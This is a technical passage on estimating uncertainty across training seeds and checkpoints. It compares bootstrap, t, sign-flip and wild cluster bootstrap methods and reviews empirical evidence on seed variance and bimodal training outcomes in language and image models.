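
Suppose we reduce each trajectory to one number, a weighted sum of its checkpoints $Z_s=\sum_t w_tY_s(t)$. For the rise from step 2,000 to step 10,000, the weights are 1 at step 10,000, −1 at step 2,000 and 0 elsewhere. With $S$ independent runs, the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Z)=\frac1S\sum_t\sum_{t'}w_tw_{t'}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(Y(t),Y(t')\big).$$

The double sum contains the covariance between every pair of checkpoints, but we don't have to estimate each one because the sum equals the variance of $Z$ across runs, which the sample variance of the five numbers estimates directly. This doesn't require choosing a block length or assuming stationarity, so the metric can trend, the learning rate can fall, and the checkpoints can be unevenly spaced.

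The run-level bootstrap is Efron's bootstrap with runs as the observations. We draw runs with replacement, keep the full trajectory of each run drawn, and recompute the mean curve or whatever statistic the claim is about. Statisticians call this a cluster bootstrap, where each run is a cluster.

Pooling the checkpoints of all runs into one larger sample makes the standard error too small when the runs plateau at different levels. Suppose five runs have ten checkpoints each on a plateau, and differences between the runs' levels make up 80% of the total variance $\sigma^2$. The pooled formula gives the average a variance of $\sigma^2/50$, or $0.02\,\sigma^2$. Even if the fluctuations within each run are independent, the true variance is $0.8\,\sigma^2/5+0.2\,\sigma^2/50=0.164\,\sigma^2$, so the pooled standard error is too small by a factor of 2.9. With infinitely many checkpoints per run,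 the variance would still be $0.16\,\sigma^2$.

Runs are independent only with respect to what the researcher varied. *Logical Equivariance in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that its fine-tuning runs all start from the same pretrained model and are independent only given that model. Their spread therefore can't show how the results would change if the pretrained model had been trained with a different seed.

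### False positives from placebo laws

Economists faced a similar problem when they compared US states over many years. To estimate the effect of a law, they often take the change in states that passed it and subtract the change in states that didn't, a method called differences-in-differences. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, tested the usual standard errors on made-up laws. Using 21 years of data on women's wages in 50 states, they picked 25 states and a starting year at random, estimated the law's "effect", and repeated this hundreds of times.

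A sound test at the 5% level should find an effect in about 5% of these trials. Treating every woman's wage as independent produced an effect in 67.5% of them. Part of the excess came from shocks that affect everyone in a state in the same year. Averaging the wages within each state and year removed that part, but the rate was still about 44%.

The rest came from serial dependence. With state and year averages removed, wages in successive years had a correlation of 0.51, and a law stays in force once passed, so a few unusual years in a row look like an effect. Switching the fictitious law on in ten random years instead lowered the false positive rate to 5%. When the law stayed in force, the rate was 15% with only seven years of data and about 5% with three. Fitting a first-order autoregression and correcting for it still left a rate of 24%, partly because the estimated correlation was too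 low, as it tends to be in short series.

In a training study, runs correspond to states, checkpoints correspond to years, and the law corresponds to a change in the training data that half the runs receive from some step on. The false positive rate would depend on the metric, but the mistake would be the same.

Bertrand and colleagues also tried solutions that treat the state as the unit. One bootstraps whole states. Another averages each state's values before and after the law, leaving two numbers per state, and uses critical values suited to small samples. The table gives the false positive rates at the 5% level.

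| Number of states | Bootstrap of whole states | Before and after averages |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 13% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 5.3% |
| 6 | 43.5% | 6.8% |

Averaging is reliable even with six states, but it has little power. It detected a true 2% effect on wages in 16% of trials with 50 states. With ten states, it detected the effect in 6.5% of trials, barely above its false-positive rate.

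The bootstrap figures for few states are less certain. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, repeated the exercise with the same bootstrap and got considerably lower rates, for reasons they couldn't explain. With six states, another way of resampling whole states found an effect only 0.1% of the time. They suspect this was due to resamples that contained only one state with the law, or only one without it, which the regression fits perfectly. Resampling whole units therefore accounts for the dependence within them, but with few units the test can find effects far too often or far too rarely.

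### Resampling seeds and examples together

A recipe-level estimate also depends on the evaluation examples. The Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues accounts for both sources of error. It starts from a table with a row for each example and a column for each seed:

1. Draw as many columns as there are seeds, with replacement.
2. Draw as many rows as there are examples, with replacement, and use the same rows for every column.
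3. Compute the metric for each drawn column and average the results.
4. Repeat, for instance 1,000 times, and use the spread of the averages.

Step 2 uses the same rows for every run because all runs are evaluated on the same examples. If those examples happen to be hard, every run scores low, and averaging over seeds doesn't remove the error. To apply the method to trajectories, we would also use the same drawn rows at every checkpoint.

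If the two methods being compared start from the same pretrained models, each resample uses the same columns and rows for both. If their models come from separate seeds, each resample draws columns separately for each method and shares only the rows.

Sellam and colleagues proved that the method works in large samples. Their theorem assumes that seeds and examples are independent random draws and that the metric is an average over examples. The squared per-example score must have a finite mean, both overall and for each seed and almost every example, which is automatic for accuracy. The numbers of seeds and examples must also grow in fixed proportion. In the proof, the error splits into a part from the examples and a part from the seeds, so the variance of the estimate is approximately

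$$\frac{\sigma_x^2}{n_x}+\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n_s},$$

where $n_x$ and $n_s$ are the numbers of examples and seeds. The theorem describes a limit with many seeds, and the authors couldn't establish how quickly the approximation improves on the way there. It therefore guarantees nothing for five seeds.

They applied the method to gender bias in their 25 BERT models, using the same correlation as before, calculated over 60 occupations. They compared two ways of using training text with swapped pronouns. One continued training each existing model on this text, and the other trained 25 new models on it from scratch. The average correlation was 0.256 with the first approach and 0.192 with the second. Whether that difference counts as significant depends on what the bootstrap resamples:

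| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Resampling only seeds answers whether new models would show the difference on these 60 occupations. Resampling only occupations answers whether these particular models would show it on others. For a claim about the training methods in general, the relevant p-value is 0.132. (A correlation isn't an average over examples, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover this case. The authors conjecture that the method works for such metrics too.)

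Pairing made another comparison much more precise, because each model served as its own baseline and much of the variation between seeds cancelled. Continued training lowered the correlation by 0.162 relative to the original models (p = 0.001), although the original models' correlations ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Measuring the rise within a run has the same advantage, because it subtracts that run's level at step 2,000.

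Test examples are usually easier to obtain than training runs, so a study may have thousands of examples but only five seeds. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, show how misleading an interval based on the examples alone can be. They compared two kinds of attribution map, which score how much each pixel of an image contributed to a network's prediction. The network predicted where a person was looking. For each kind of map, they blacked out the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the predicted direction moved, using five seeds and 2,996 images of one person.

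With 10% of pixels deleted, the new method moved the prediction 1.97 degrees further than the standard one. A bootstrap over images gave an interval of 1.88 to 2.07. The standard deviation of the difference across the five seeds was 0.47, which gives a 95% $t$ interval of 1.39 to 2.55, about six times as wide. All five seeds favoured the new method, so the conclusion held.

With 90% of pixels deleted, the standard method led by 0.35 degrees. The image-based interval of 0.32 to 0.39 excluded zero, but the seed-level test gave p = 0.42. The seed-level interval is about 30 times as wide as the image-based interval in this case, so widening image-based intervals by a fixed factor can't make up for missing seeds.

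The result was similar when they predicted object orientation with a larger network, ResNet50. The new method was better by 7.54 degrees on average, with an image-level interval of 7.22 to 7.86. It was better by 6 to 19 degrees on four seeds and worse by 2 degrees on one, which gave a seed-level p-value of 0.094.

### How few seeds defeat the bootstrap

With three runs A, B and C, there are 27 equally likely ways to draw three with replacement. Ignoring order, only ten of them are distinct:

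- AAA, BBB and CCC each have probability 1/27.
- The six resamples with one run drawn twice, such as AAB, each have probability 3/27.
- ABC has probability 6/27.

The usual 95% percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled means. With three runs, the lowest possible mean comes from drawing the lowest run three times, which has a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%. Since this exceeds 2.5%, the 2.5th percentile is the lowest run. By the same argument, the 97.5th percentile is the highest run, so the "95% interval" is the range of the data, even with ten thousand resamples.

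If the distribution across seeds is continuous and symmetric, the range of three runs covers the mean with probability exactly 75%. Each run is equally likely to fall above or below the mean, and the range misses the mean only when all three runs fall on the same side, which has probability $2\times(1/2)^3=25\%$.

With more runs, the percentile interval no longer equals the range, but it is still too short. For a mean, the bootstrap standard error is on average $\sqrt{(S-1)/S}$ times the usual one, because it divides the sum of squared deviations by $S$ instead of $S-1$. More importantly, the multiplier 1.96 is too small when the standard deviation is estimated from only a few runs. The third column of the table shows the resulting coverage for normally distributed runs. The last two columns are for the alternatives described below.

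| Runs | Distinct resamples | Coverage of bootstrap standard error × 1.96 | Half-width of 95% $t$ interval, in standard deviations | Smallest two-sided sign-flip p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 75% | 2.48 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 35 | 81% | 1.59 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 126 | 85% | 1.24 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 462 | 87% | 1.05 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 90% | 0.72 | 0.002 |

Bootstrap p-values can be even more misleading. The Multi-Bootstrap's p-value is the fraction of resamples that fall on the wrong side of zero. In the fictitious experiment, all five runs rose, so every resample has a positive mean and the p-value is exactly 0, as it would be with only two runs that both rose.

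Some recent studies present bootstrap intervals from a few seeds only as descriptions of the observed runs. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) calculated all $4^4=256$ ordered resamples of its four seeds. It describes the intervals as showing how well these runs agree, and lists the four individual results beside them. Li (2026), in *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD*, likewise calls bootstrap ranges from three or four seeds descriptive. Intervals labelled this way are harmless, but they don't support a claim about new seeds.

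### Student's t with one number per run

The simplest alternative is the $t$ interval that Student introduced in 1908 for small samples. With one summary per run and sample standard deviation $s$, it is

$$\bar Z\pm t_{S-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt S},$$

where $t_{S-1}$ is the critical value with $S-1$ degrees of freedom. The rises in the fictitious experiment, 0.42, 0.51, 0.38, 0.60 and 0.05, have a mean of 0.392 and a standard deviation of 0.209. The standard error is 0.094 and the critical value is 2.78, so the interval is 0.392 ± 0.26, or 0.13 to 0.65. The bootstrap interval is only ±0.16.

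The larger multiplier accounts for the error in $s$, and it is exact if the runs are independent draws from one normal distribution. It falls steeply as the first few runs are added. Going from three runs to five reduces the expected width of the interval by about half, and going from five to ten reduces it by about another 40%.

Ibragimov and Müller (2010), whose $t$-test on block means came up in the comparison of plateaus, showed that the estimates from each block or other group of data can have different variances, as long as they are independent and approximately normal. At the 5% level, unequal variances only make the test more cautious. This is useful when some runs have fewer checkpoints or noisier metrics than others. The $t$ interval therefore also works for many symmetric distributions with heavy tails, since these can arise from mixing normal distributions with different variances.

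In their applications, normality usually comes from averaging many observations within each group. Cameron and colleagues name this as a condition of the approach, along with being able to estimate the model separately within each group. Training runs only partly meet the first condition. Averaging over a long plateau makes the contribution of the within-run fluctuation $u_s$ roughly normal and very small, but saving more checkpoints can't make the seed deviation $b_s$ normal if it isn't normal across seeds.

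The $t$ interval can also include uncertainty from the test data. With three seeds, we could add the variance from a bootstrap over the test data to $s^2/3$, take the square root as the standard error, and keep the critical value for two degrees of freedom, 4.30. This value is conservative if most of the variance comes from the test data, because we can estimate that variance much more precisely from a large test set than we can estimate the variance between seeds from three runs.

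### Flipping signs

A sign-flip test assumes symmetry instead of normality. Under the null hypothesis, the two checkpoints are interchangeable, so a run is as likely to fall by a given amount as to rise by it. All $2^5=32$ combinations of signs for the five observed changes are then equally likely. The two-sided p-value is the fraction of these combinations whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. Because all five runs rose, only the observed combination and the one with every sign reversed meet this condition, which gives a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625.

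A two-sided sign-flip test on $k$ runs cannot give a p-value below $2/2^k$. The minimum is 0.0625 with five runs, so the test needs at least six to reach the 5% level. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses ranks instead of values, has the same minimum. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) mentions this limit for its five paired seeds. It treats agreement among seeds as a consistency check and bases its inferences on a bootstrap that resamples participants and seeds together. This can give smaller p-values but has the usual problems of bootstrapping with few seeds.

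The sign-flip test also gives an interval. To test a candidate value $\mu_0$ for the mean rise, we subtract it from each rise before flipping signs. The p-value is 0.0625 when $\mu_0$ lies below all five rises or above all of them, and larger otherwise. The range of the data, 0.05 to 0.60, is therefore a 93.75% interval for the mean, and five runs are too few to get a 95% interval this way.

We can also use the test to check whether two recipes with paired seeds differ anywhere during training. In each pair, we subtract one trajectory from the other. We then flip the signs of entire difference curves and record the largest absolute mean across pairs at any checkpoint. Because each curve stays intact, the test allows any dependence between checkpoints, and taking the maximum accounts for having looked at all of them. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is still 0.0625.

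### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap of Cameron and colleagues extends sign flipping to regressions. It works like this:

1. Fit the regression with the hypothesis imposed, for instance that a change in the training data had no effect.
2. For each run, toss a coin and either keep all its residuals or reverse the sign of all of them.
3. Add these residuals to the fitted values to make a new dataset.
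4. Fit the full regression to the new data and calculate the $t$ statistic, with a standard error that allows for dependence within runs.
5. Repeat, and compare the original $t$ statistic with the results.

Every resample keeps all the original runs, so it always includes both treated and untreated ones. When Cameron and colleagues applied the method to the placebo laws, its false positive rate was about 5%, even with six states.

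They also reanalysed a US tax reform that made health insurance cheaper for the self-employed, with eight years as the clusters. The estimated effect on coverage was 5.5 percentage points, and they tested the hypothesis that the true effect was 4 points. The p-value was 0.043 with normal critical values, 0.090 with a $t$ distribution with six degrees of freedom, 0.070 with the wild cluster bootstrap, and 0.209 with a bootstrap of whole clusters, which they consider implausibly large. The data and the estimate were the same each time, so whether the result was significant depended only on the method.

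For a single mean with one number per run, the wild cluster bootstrap gives the same p-value as the sign-flip test. Flipping signs doesn't change the sum of the squared values, so a combination of signs with a larger absolute mean also has a larger absolute $t$ statistic. Both methods give p = 0.0625 for our five runs if the program counts ties with the original result. If it counts only strictly more extreme results, it will report p = 0.

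This connection to sign-flip tests also helps explain why the method can work with few clusters, although the original theory assumed many. Canay, Santos and Shaikh (2021) used it to show when the method remains valid as each cluster grows but the number of clusters stays fixed. Their conditions require the explanatory variables to be similarly distributed across clusters, and they rely on large clusters to make each cluster's contribution approximately normal and hence symmetric. For training runs, the variation across seeds must itself be symmetric.

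If half the runs receive a different recipe and seeds aren't paired, a permutation test is simpler. If the recipes are equivalent, any division of the runs into two groups was equally likely, so we can compare the observed difference with the differences from all possible divisions. In an earlier version of their paper, Bertrand and colleagues recommended this kind of test, with placebo laws as the alternative assignments, and found it worked well with any number of states. The test doesn't assume normality or symmetry, but it too has a smallest possible p-value. With three runs per recipe, there are 20 divisions, so the minimum is 2/20, or 0.1; with four, it is 2/70, or 0.029.

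### What the outlying run does

Applied to the five rises, the methods give the following results. All of them assume that the runs are independent.

| Method | Result | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, standard error × 1.96 | Mean 0.23 to 0.56 | Five runs represent all possible runs well |
| Bootstrap, percentile | Mean 0.21 to 0.53 | Same |
| Student's $t$ | Mean 0.13 to 0.65; p = 0.014 for no rise | Normal distribution across seeds |
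| Sign flips | Mean 0.05 to 0.60 (93.75%); p = 0.0625 for no rise | Symmetric distribution across seeds |
| Range of the data | Median 0.05 to 0.60 (93.75%) | Continuous distribution across seeds |

The interval in the last row is the same as the sign-flip test's, but it is for the median. Each run is equally likely to fall above or below the median whatever the shape of the distribution, so the interval doesn't require a symmetric distribution. The same reasoning gives an interval for the median emergence time.

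The rise in run 5 was only 0.05, which casts doubt on both normality and symmetry. Without that run, the mean would be 0.478, the standard deviation would fall from 0.209 to 0.098, and the $t$ interval would be 0.32 to 0.63. A test of whether run 5 came from the same normal distribution as the other four gives a p-value of 0.03. But we singled out run 5 because it was the most extreme of five, and multiplying by five to allow for that gives 0.15. Five values are too few to tell whether the distribution is normal.

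Run 5 also never met the criterion for an induction head. The distribution of outcomes may therefore have two peaks, one for runs that form the head and one for runs that don't. Suppose a fifth of all runs fail to form the head and the rest are almost identical. In a third of five-run studies ($0.8^5=33\%$), no run would fail, and every interval in the table for the mean would be narrow and miss the true mean, which the failures pull down. Coverage could then be at most 67% with five runs and 49% with three.

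Leaving out run 5 would change the claim to one about runs in which the head forms. That can be a reasonable claim, but the researcher must have chosen the exclusion rule before seeing the results, and should also report an estimate of how often runs fail. One failure in five runs gives an exact 95% interval of 0.5% to 72% for the failure rate, assuming only that the runs are independent and equally likely to fail. Five runs are too few to estimate the rate of a rare outcome precisely.

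## How much runs with different seeds differ

Five runs are too few to reveal the shape of the distribution across seeds, but several groups have trained ten, eighty or thousands of runs with the same recipe. Their results show how large seed differences tend to be and when a mean with an interval describes them badly.

### Benchmark scores of ten 7B models

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter language models on 210 billion tokens each. The runs differed only in their initial weights. For each benchmark, they calculated the standard deviation of the score across the ten runs at each of 21 checkpoints, then averaged the 21 values. They also gave the 95% margin of error due to the finite number of test questions.

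They found that the seed standard deviation was generally well below this margin. But the margin is 1.96 standard errors, so the comparison makes seed differences look relatively small. Dividing the margin by 1.96 puts both on the same scale:

| Benchmark | Questions | Mean final score | Standard deviation across seeds, points | Standard error from the questions, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
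| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9% | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 42.7% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 16.4% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 29.1% | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.57 | 0.37 |

On the last four benchmarks, seeds contributed more uncertainty than the choice of questions.

Question format can affect the variation between seeds as much as the number of questions. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, and these models had barely learned to answer with a letter. Comparing the probabilities the models gave to each answer's text instead raised the average score to 37.5% and reduced the seed standard deviation from 0.57 to 0.22. Scores also rose much more steadily during training, with the rank correlation between score and training time increasing from 0.09 to 0.95.

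The standard deviation across seeds changed during training on some benchmarks, although Madaan and colleagues describe it as relatively constant. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it was 1.75 at the final checkpoint, compared with 1.11 on average, while on HellaSwag it was 0.12, compared with 0.21. An error bar for a particular step should therefore use the standard deviation at that step. Even with ten runs, if scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation still extends from 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate.

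### The part that comes from the test set

Two equally good networks make different mistakes, so one will usually score higher on a finite test set by luck. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (2024, first circulated in 2023 as *Calibrated Chaos*), Jordan measured how much of the spread across seeds is due to this luck. Jordan trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs, 60,000 times for each of several training lengths.

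After 64 passes through the data, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in test accuracy. Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other, so seeds that did well on one set of images were hardly better on new ones.

The variance across runs on a test set of $n$ examples is, on average,

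$$V_{\text{test}}=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)V_{\text{true}}+\frac1n V_{\text{example}}.$$

$V_{\text{true}}$ is the variance across runs of accuracy on an unlimited supply of examples. $V_{\text{example}}$ is how much the result on a single example, right or wrong, varies across runs. Rearranging gives an unbiased estimate from one test set:

$$\hat V_{\text{true}}=\frac{n}{n-1}\Big(V_{\text{test}}-\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\Big),$$

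where $v_i$ is the variance across runs on example $i$. The table gives the resulting standard deviations in percentage points.

| Training | Observed on the test set | Estimated for unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 |

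Most of the spread was therefore luck for fully trained image classifiers, but not for short training or for the unstable fine-tuning of BERT-large. Real differences between runs were also larger on images unlike the training data. On sketches, for example, the ImageNet networks had an estimated true standard deviation of 0.257 points. This matters for interpretability because its test inputs, such as repeated random tokens, are often very unlike the training text.

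In the model $Y=\mu+b+u+e$, the spread across runs at one checkpoint contains the seed deviation $b$, the within-run fluctuation $u$ and the part of the measurement error $e$ that differs between runs. It doesn't contain the measurement error common to all runs, so a $t$ interval needs the separate allowance for test examples. The interval should not subtract the run-specific measurement error, because the average score contains that error too. Jordan subtracts it to determine whether some runs are really better than others.

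A handful of seeds is usually too few to estimate the true variance between runs. In the 64-pass experiment, the true variance was about 5% of the observed variance, but a variance estimated from five runs is typically off by about 71%. It would take roughly 830 runs to reduce the typical error to the size of the true variance.

For two-class classification, Jordan derived a formula that needs only one run. It assumes that $V_{\text{true}}$ is negligible and that repeated runs are calibrated as a group. For example, among images that 30% of runs label "cat", 30% should be cats. Under these assumptions, the variance across seeds on the test set is about $\text{error rate}/(2n)$. With a 10% error rate and 1,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.7 points. The formula fitted 511 two-class tasks very closely ($R^2=0.996$), but it can't be used to detect real differences between runs because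 it assumes they are negligible.

### How runs diverge during training

Runs with similar accuracy can still give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each Pythia run's multiple-choice answers with those of the original run, using Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. They suspect the early peak arose because all the models began with the same wrong answers.

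They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict properties such as a word's part of speech from the model's internal representations. Across seeds and sizes, probe scores began to rise around step 1,000, and most levelled off around step 10,000. The curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.99. This is weaker evidence of identical timing than it may seem, because any two curves that rise early and then flatten correlate strongly.

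Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the models' full predictions for the next token. They used five of the ten seeds at each size and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of runs,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)},$$

which is zero when two runs give every token $w$ the same probability. They found four phases:

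- Until about step 16, all runs predict nearly uniform probabilities, and the distance between them hardly changes.
- From step 16 to 256, the runs become much more alike as they learn how common each token is.
- From step 256 to 2,000, they diverge sharply as they begin to use context.
- From step 2,000 onwards, they slowly become more alike again. Larger models do so faster, while the smallest end up about as far apart as they began.

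The average prediction error fell throughout, so during the third phase the runs were all improving but in different ways. Predictions of rare tokens ended up less alike than they were before training. The seed deviation $b_s(t)$ thus changes considerably over training, and its size at the end is a poor guide to the period in which induction heads form. (Five runs make ten pairs, but each run belongs to four of them, so an interval for the average divergence should resample runs, not pairs.)

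Two of the 50 Pythia runs, both with 410 million parameters, went wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues flagged runs whose final accuracy on any of four benchmarks was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. This rule is weak evidence by itself, because about five of the 200 accuracies would cross the threshold by chance if they were normally distributed. It can also miss failures that occur together. If two of ten runs were equally bad and the other eight were identical, each bad run would be only 1.9 standard deviations below the mean. Stronger evidence is that only these two runs had sudden spikes in training loss.

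The researchers also sorted checkpoints into five states based on statistics of the weights. At 160 million parameters, the steps at which runs changed state had a spread of at most 1,600. At 410 million, the spread was over 20,000 steps for the first three changes, even without the two outliers. This wider spread might suggest that larger models are less stable. The outliers add little support, because two failures placed at random among the 50 runs would land at the same size 18% of the time, and the exact 95% interval for the failure rate at 410 million parameters is 2.5% to 56%.

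### When runs fall into two groups

On some tasks, runs with different seeds fall into two distinct groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds per model size. At many sizes, the results formed one cluster of runs that had learned to handle longer numbers and another of runs that had mostly failed.

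Differences between seeds can make the effect of model size look either smooth or abrupt. Researchers often use the same seed number at every size, but the resulting initial weights are unrelated, so each size is in effect a new random draw. In a counting task with 250 seeds, Zhao and colleagues found one seed whose accuracy jumped between two sizes and another whose accuracy rose almost linearly. The jump happened because one draw came from the cluster of failed runs and the next from the cluster of successful ones. On the addition task, the most common score also jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly grew gradually. A jump during a single training run needs a different explanation, because all its checkpoints come from the same draw.

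The clusters remained visible in continuous measures of loss, so they weren't just an artefact of scoring answers as right or wrong. They also appeared in a grammar task, for which the researchers trained 80 runs per setting from scratch. Most six-layer models learned the correct rule for forming English questions and scored 100% on the test sentences, but some learned a simpler rule and scored 0%. The distribution of training loss across 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, so runs can have similar average loss while differing completely in a particular ability.

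In a third experiment, they gave Alibaba's pretrained Qwen2.5 models new random weights in the final attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around the guessing rate or above. All 80 runs of each model shared the rest of its pretrained weights, so the results show how much retraining varies, not how much new pretraining runs would vary.

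With two clusters, the mean may describe no run at all. If a share $p$ of runs succeeds with average score $m_1$ and the rest fail with average $m_0$, then

$$\text{mean}=p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0,\qquad \text{variance}=p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)^2+\text{variance within the clusters}.$$

As before, the $t$ interval fails mainly in studies that happen to include no failed runs. If successful runs score 100% and failed runs 0%, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval for the mean is:

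| Chance that a run succeeds | Coverage with 5 runs | Coverage with 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 98% |
| 80% | 67% | 89% |
| 90% | 41% | 65% |
| 95% | 23% | 40% |

Even where coverage is good, the interval may be useless. One success in five gives −36% to 76%.

Readers learn more when a report shows every run and gives the success rate separately from the average score of the successful runs. In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the models became wider because the chance of success did, while the successful runs improved steadily. However, finding out whether there is a second cluster takes many runs. If 10% of runs fail, 29 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

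### Initial weights or data order

Jordan also varied the initial weights and the data order separately. After four passes through CIFAR-10, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.38 points, compared with 0.45 when all sources of randomness varied. After 64 passes, the figures were 0.158 and 0.160.

Tiny changes produced almost as much disagreement between runs as different seeds did. When a single initial weight was multiplied by 1.001, the resulting network disagreed with the unaltered one on 5.14% of test images after 128 passes, compared with 5.19% for networks from different seeds.

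This bears on studies, including the original Pythia, in which all models share one data order. The total variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid\text{order})\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[Y\mid\text{order}]\big).$$

After 64 passes, varying the initial weights alone gave nearly the full variance. When this happens, the second term must be close to zero, which means the average over initial weights hardly depends on the data order, so fixing the order does little harm.

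Language models may behave the same way, but the evidence is limited. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times in each condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both varied. If the variances from the two sources added, the combined standard deviation would be about 0.0105, and five runs per condition are too few to rule that out. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports substantial differences in benchmark accuracy between 1.3-billion-parameter models even with the data order fixed, although HellaSwag scores were fairly stable.

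The PolyPythias release has extra 160-million-parameter runs meant to separate the effects of initial weights and data order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) checked these runs' first checkpoints and found that the ones supposed to differ only in initial weights have the same initial weights and data order as the original Pythia model, so they are slightly perturbed repeats of it. Even so, by the end of training their weights were about as far from the original's as those of the runs with a different data order.

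This casts doubt on one finding of *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which used these variants to study which kinds of text most influence a model at each stage of training. It found that the pattern was highly consistent when only the initial weights varied and somewhat more sensitive to data order. If the first comparison used the mislabelled runs, it isn't evidence about the effect of initial weights. The study's broader result, that the pattern is similar across ordinary seeds, doesn't depend on those runs.

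### Checkpoints as a substitute for seeds

Training more seeds takes a lot of compute, while late checkpoints often take no extra compute, so it would be useful to estimate the variation between seeds from the fluctuation between checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues found that the two are correlated across benchmarks, but this doesn't even show that seeds lead to different levels. To measure seed noise, they averaged the last checkpoints of each run, 20 in their plots, and took the standard deviation of those averages across runs. Averages of 20 fluctuating values still vary, and they vary more for noisier benchmarks, so the correlation could be high even if every run settled at exactly the same level.

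Serial dependence also makes checkpoint noise hard to measure, because values close together in a correlated series vary less than the series as a whole. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, the standard deviation of 20 checkpoints is typically 68% of its long-run value, and that of five checkpoints is 43%. Heineman and colleagues treat checkpoint scores as independent when they recommend how many to use.

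Fluctuation between checkpoints of one run is a worse substitute for variation between seeds when the learning rate is falling, because the fluctuation shrinks while runs that have settled at different levels stay apart. Neighbouring checkpoints also make mostly the same mistakes on the test set, so the spread between them leaves out much of the chance variation that Jordan found between separate runs.

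The proxy can be too large or too small. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training first on artificial bracket sequences helps a model learn language. With 3 billion parameters and three seeds, the average benchmark gain was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, a standard deviation of 0.12. The standard deviation across checkpoints was 0.5, so the proxy looks too large here, although three runs are also compatible with a true seed standard deviation of 0.7. On a grammar benchmark, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) also found that some identical setups with 154-million-parameter models gained from this kind of start in one run and lost in another.

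Another way to save compute is to repeat only the end of training instead of the whole run. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a 1.6-billion-parameter model 90% of the way through training and finished it three times on different data. The average benchmark score had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, though one task ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. Because the three versions shared the first 90% of training, comparing them can't reveal differences that arise earlier.

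Checkpoint noise can help researchers choose benchmarks. To use it as an error bar for a new recipe, they would first have to train a similar recipe with several seeds and measure the ratio of seed noise to checkpoint noise for the same metric and stage of training. They would then have to assume that the ratio holds for the new recipe. Ten runs estimate the seed standard deviation to within about 24%.

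### Models trained only once

Developers usually train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, only once, and the largest models with repeated pretraining runs described here have 7 billion parameters. Results from these smaller models conflict on whether seeds matter less as models grow. Across seeds, larger Pythia models made more similar predictions, but the largest size trained with several seeds had the least consistent phases. In the grammar task, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, and the split between complete success and complete failure appeared with six layers.

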